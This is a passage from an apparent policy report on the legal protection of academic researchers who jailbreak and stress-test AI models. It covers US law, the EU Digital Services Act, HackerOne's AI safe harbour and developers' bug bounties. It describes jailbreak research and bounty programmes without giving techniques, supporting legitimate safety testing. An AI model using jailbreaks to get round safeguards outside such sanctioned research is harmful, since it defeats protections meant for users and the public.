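Companies face fewer legal restrictions when they test their own systems. They can authorize the tests themselves, which removes the contract problem and most of the anti-hacking problem. Academics need the developer's agreement to get the same protection, however much funding they have. Companies lose this advantage when they test a rival's systems, and may then face more legal difficulty than a university because of competition law and bans on building competing products.

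A company has no special legal protection once a test reaches somebody else's computer. OpenAI faces a state lawsuit that a university would probably have avoided, but it has the lawyers and income to survive it. Regulators and plaintiffs are also drawn to wealthy companies, so the number of suits against companies is a poor measure of a university's legal risk.

A general counsel would therefore have good reason to require a university laboratory to disconnect an AI agent from the internet before giving it a hacking task. AISI and Anthropic both tightened controls on internet access after their own incidents. The same reasoning does not justify refusing an ordinary jailbreak study, in which a chatbot only writes text and cannot act on anyone else's system.

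## What happened when legal risk was reduced

If fear of legal trouble stops researchers from attempting studies, they should attempt more once the risk falls. Governments and companies have reduced several legal risks since 2015. Most of these changes did little about account suspensions and contract claims, the risks AI testers mention most often.

### Two American changes for security research

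The Librarian of Congress adopted the Section 1201 exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. At first it covered only certain devices, such as consumer products, cars and some medical implants. The Librarian dropped the device limits in 2018, and in 2021 removed a condition that the research must not break any other law. Until then, a researcher who violated the CFAA could lose the exemption as well. The exemption offers no defence against a CFAA or contract claim, and it does little to protect someone testing a chatbot that runs on a company's servers.

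The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy reduced the risk of prosecution under the CFAA. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Her company had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI systems.

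There is no well-known count of the studies that followed either change. The 2022 policy probably did not have a large effect, because prosecutors rarely charged academics for security research before it, and the policy does not stop companies from suing. Doe and Whittaker's survey found that fear of threats was still affecting some people's work more than three years later. The survey cannot show whether the policy helped, because its questions and respondents differ too much from those in the NTIA's 2016 report.

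### Portugal, Germany and the UK

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect people who look for security flaws in the public interest, and the change was due to take effect in April 2026. To be protected, researchers must report a flaw promptly, do no more than they need to find it and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. The law does not protect phishing or attacks that overload a service. Its protection is stronger than that of the American charging policy because prosecutors cannot withdraw it, but it applies only to criminal charges, not to claims for breach of contract. It is unclear whether a Portuguese court would treat dangerous advice from a chatbot as a security flaw.

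Germany's justice ministry published a similar proposal in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed shortly afterwards and the bill lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. The UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. Both governments may have gone further since.

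### A right to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to obtain data, which goes further than a defence against punishment. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that reach 45 million users in the EU. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) call this the first legal right of its kind for independent researchers and describe two routes. Article 40(12) covers data already public on the service. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data, such as records of what users saw and what moderators did.

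The detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their own early request failed and draw lessons for later applicants. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

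Public data has led to more enforcement, mostly against X. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026) and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). X is still fighting the fine, and the US government says it will join the challenge (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

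Researchers can also go to court themselves. In the United States, X had sued people studying it, but in Berlin the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International sued X for access to public data. The court confirmed that Article 40(12) gives researchers an enforceable right and that they can sue in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

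Article 40 now covers one major AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to a conference speaker cited in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT was listed as a search engine because it includes search functions and the Act has no separate category for AI. The extra duties begin four months after a company receives notice of its designation, so they should start around December 2026.

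The public-data route may be of little use for studying ChatGPT because conversations are private. Vetted researchers might be able to request internal records of how often its filters fail in ordinary use, which outsiders cannot measure today, but the Digital Services Act does not give anyone permission to jailbreak ChatGPT. The Act also covers only designated services, as the European Commission (2025) explains, so providers of undesignated chatbots have no obligations to researchers under Article 40. Researchers outside the EU can in principle apply for access too, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

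It is too early to measure whether any of this has increased research. In spring 2025, before the new rules, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers about their needs and the barriers they faced (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Repeating that survey would give a useful comparison. But if studies of X become more common in 2027, that may be because researchers can get the data for free again, not because they fear lawsuits less.

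### The legal and technical safe harbours

AI testers need permission from the company whose model they test, and the company can give it without a new law. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. In one, a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers. It would treat their testing as authorised under the CFAA, make no Section 1201 claim and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

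Under the technical safe harbour, which deals with accounts, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or using other people's data.

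A company still has to tell researchers from criminals, and Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do so. It could judge afterwards, through an appeals process that outsiders can check, or it could let trusted organisations such as universities approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to social media data.

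Advance approval would make access fairer for people without friends at the company, but it could make universities more cautious. If the university had to approve each tester and answer for misuse, its lawyers could refuse, which they often can't do today. A university that adopted this system would need to decide quickly and let researchers appeal, or it could block studies that now go ahead.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research", which shows that researchers can influence a developer's policy. However, the change was only to OpenAI's legal promise. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a legal promise alone does not stop a company from suspending a researcher's account or limiting how many queries they can send.

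### Reporting flaws and HackerOne's statement

A safe harbour works better if researchers know how to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a central body to pass reports to every developer affected. Such a body would help because jailbreaks often transfer between models. A student whose jailbreak works on four chatbots currently has to find four reporting channels and may have legal protection from only one of the companies.

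HackerOne announced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it waives any terms that would interfere with good-faith research on its own AI systems, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers investigating a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include many tests for bias as well as jailbreaks.

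The statement has three gaps that matter to academics:

- It covers research that the tester reports to the company while the programme is active, so a team that publishes without reporting may have no protection.
- A company cannot authorise tests of someone else's model, which leaves out many products built on another developer's AI.
- Copying a model to create a competing product may not count as good faith. An academic who measures a model's size should be safe, but a team that releases a free copy might not be.

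The statement also includes no express promise about account suspensions. Waiving the terms removes one reason for closing an account, but if an automated filter closed a researcher's account, the researcher would still have to persuade the company to reopen it.

### The EU's ban on retaliation

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The code combines both kinds of safe harbour in one sentence. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results.

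Evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases where a longer delay is necessary. That limit is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days that security researchers usually allow. A delay of that length is also much less harmful to a doctoral student than a company's right to veto the paper.

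The protection appears in a passage about evaluators who apply under published criteria and whom the company agrees to give free access, so it may not cover a student who pays for an ordinary account and never applies. The chapter deals with severe risks from the most advanced models, and a test for copied film images could fall outside it. A researcher would probably have to complain to the Commission instead of suing for breach, because companies make the commitment as a way of complying with EU law.

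OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise, and Meta refused to sign.

### What developers had adopted by 2026

Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The companies have since expanded their bug bounties. The table below draws mainly on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

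| Developer | Bug bounty | Main limit for academics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public programme for safety flaws, plus up to $25,000 for a biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 (April to June 2026) | Public programme excludes jailbreaks, and the biology one required secrecy |
| Anthropic | Private programme, up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Secrecy agreement |
| Google | Open programme for AI flaws and abuse, up to $20,000 | Some flaws do not qualify, and Google expects notice before publication |
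| Meta | Open programme, up to $30,000, with a conditional safe harbour | Privacy and security flaws only |
| xAI | Programme for ordinary security flaws, up to $20,000 | Excludes model behaviour |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None that the institute could find | No agreed channel |

A bounty reduces a tester's legal risk but may not add to public research. OpenAI's biology bounty programme put all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. A doctoral student who joined could earn $25,000 but could not freely include the jailbreak in a thesis. Secrecy is easy to justify when a finding could help someone make a weapon, but it gives academics much less reason to take part.

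OpenAI's attitude has changed considerably since 2024, when it threatened to ban users who tried to expose a model's hidden reasoning. The public programme it launched in March 2026 accepts reports of models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans (OpenAI (2026)). The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private campaigns.

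In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered safety researchers about $1,000 in API credits, but the companies' standard usage policies still applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). A team could therefore break a company's rules by using its credits for an unapproved jailbreak study.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour would close some of these gaps if the developers adopted it. Anthropic and xAI already run programmes through HackerOne, so either could adopt it by changing a setting, but the institute's description of those programmes does not mention that either had. Adoption may be slow. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 29% of the programmes visible to one researcher's account (171 of 590) had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. HackerOne now turns that one on by default for new programmes, but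 companies must opt in to the AI version.

### Objections to safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues respond to the concern that criminals would pose as researchers. They say the protection depends on what someone did and applies only to those who followed the rules, so a person who sold a jailbreak or used it to commit fraud would have no defence. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but it is less convincing for the technical one. A company that sees an account asking for hundreds of weapon recipes has to decide within hours whether to close it, and the owner may not have published anything yet. Registering researchers in advance would help, but it would give universities or companies more control.

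A related objection is that more testing would weaken a model's safeguards, because attackers can learn from each published jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues reply that criminals already look for jailbreaks, and that the rules would give the company time to fix a flaw before publication. But the objection has become stronger since 2024 because the models have become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A jailbreak that gave the public those abilities could do much more damage than one that made a 2024 chatbot write abusive text. It is reasonable to require private reporting and longer delays for such findings, but not to threaten the person who reports them.

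Companies can also withdraw their promises, though HackerOne tries to limit this. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company cannot remove protection retroactively, cannot decide alone what counts as good faith and needs HackerOne's help to switch off the AI safe harbour. In 2024, by contrast, Meta and Anthropic had reserved the sole right to decide what counted as good faith. A student who tested a model while a clear promise was in force could also tell a court that they had relied on it. None of this protects tests run after a promise is withdrawn, which is a problem for anyone planning a three-year thesis. A statute would last longer, but it would take years to pass and would still need to deal with account suspensions.

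### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Counting jailbreak papers before and after a company adopted a safe harbour cannot reliably show whether the policy led to more research. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and research on chatbots grew quickly for reasons unrelated to law, so almost any policy change after that date would seem to have worked.

Researchers can subtract some of that growth by comparing OpenAI with another company. OpenAI widened its safe harbour in early 2024, while Longpre and colleagues found no safe harbour at Google. Suppose academics published these numbers of jailbreak papers, which are invented for illustration.

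| Model tested | Year before | Year after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 40 | 100 | 150% |
| Google's | 20 | 45 | 125% |

Papers on OpenAI's models rose from 40 to 100, and the safe harbour might account for 10 of the 60 extra papers. If papers on OpenAI's models had grown at the same rate as papers on Google's models, there would have been 40 × 2.25, or 90, without the safe harbour.

Even the estimate of 10 could be wrong. OpenAI's models may have become more popular that year, so the researchers would need to check that papers about the two companies had been growing at similar rates beforehand. Some academics might also have switched from Google's models to OpenAI's because of the promise, which would widen the gap without increasing research overall. OpenAI already had a reputation for lax enforcement, so its promise may have changed little in practice.

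Studying many companies that adopt the same safe harbour at different times would be more reliable. HackerOne displays a badge on the page of each programme that adopts its AI statement, so researchers could record the dates and compare early adopters with companies that had not yet adopted. The result would still be biased because companies that welcome research are likely to adopt first. HackerOne could solve that problem by encouraging companies to adopt in a random order.

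The comparison should measure more than the number of papers, because legal caution also affects which problems testers choose and whom they tell. A successful safe harbour might lead to more tests of image generators, or to earlier public warnings, without increasing the number of studies. The comparison should also include a survey of whether researchers knew about the safe harbour, since it could not have changed the plans of those who didn't.

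ChatGPT's designation allows another comparison. From about December 2026, European academics should have a right to request data about ChatGPT that they lack for undesignated chatbots. If research on ChatGPT grows faster in Europe than elsewhere, Article 40 may be the reason, although successful applications from academics outside the EU would make the difference harder to detect.

### Whether university lawyers changed their advice

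The surveys covered researchers but not university lawyers, so a change in the lawyers' advice could easily have gone unrecorded. But a careful lawyer would have had little reason to change position on most AI studies, because neither the copyright exemption nor the charging policy affects whether a student has broken OpenAI's terms or who would pay to defend a lawsuit. A written waiver of the terms does affect these matters, and a contracts office can keep it on file and cite it if someone later asks why the office approved the study. If lawyers respond to any of these reforms, it will probably be to a safe harbour that names AI research and has someone other than the company judge good faith.

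Article 40 differs in that it gives universities more to do. Researchers who want internal data must belong to a research organisation and show that they can keep the data secure, which they would struggle to do without the university's help. A university might therefore become more involved in this research while its lawyers remain just as cautious about scraping or jailbreaks.

The easiest way to look for a change would be to compare university guidance on AI tools and online contracts from before and after January 2026, to see whether any of it mentions a safe harbour. Many universities post this guidance online, and web archives keep old versions. Public universities in the United States must also release many of their records on request, and these could include the dates and outcomes of contract reviews. The records would not include advice that lawyers give by telephone, but they could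 show whether universities answer requests to test a model faster when the model has a safe harbour.
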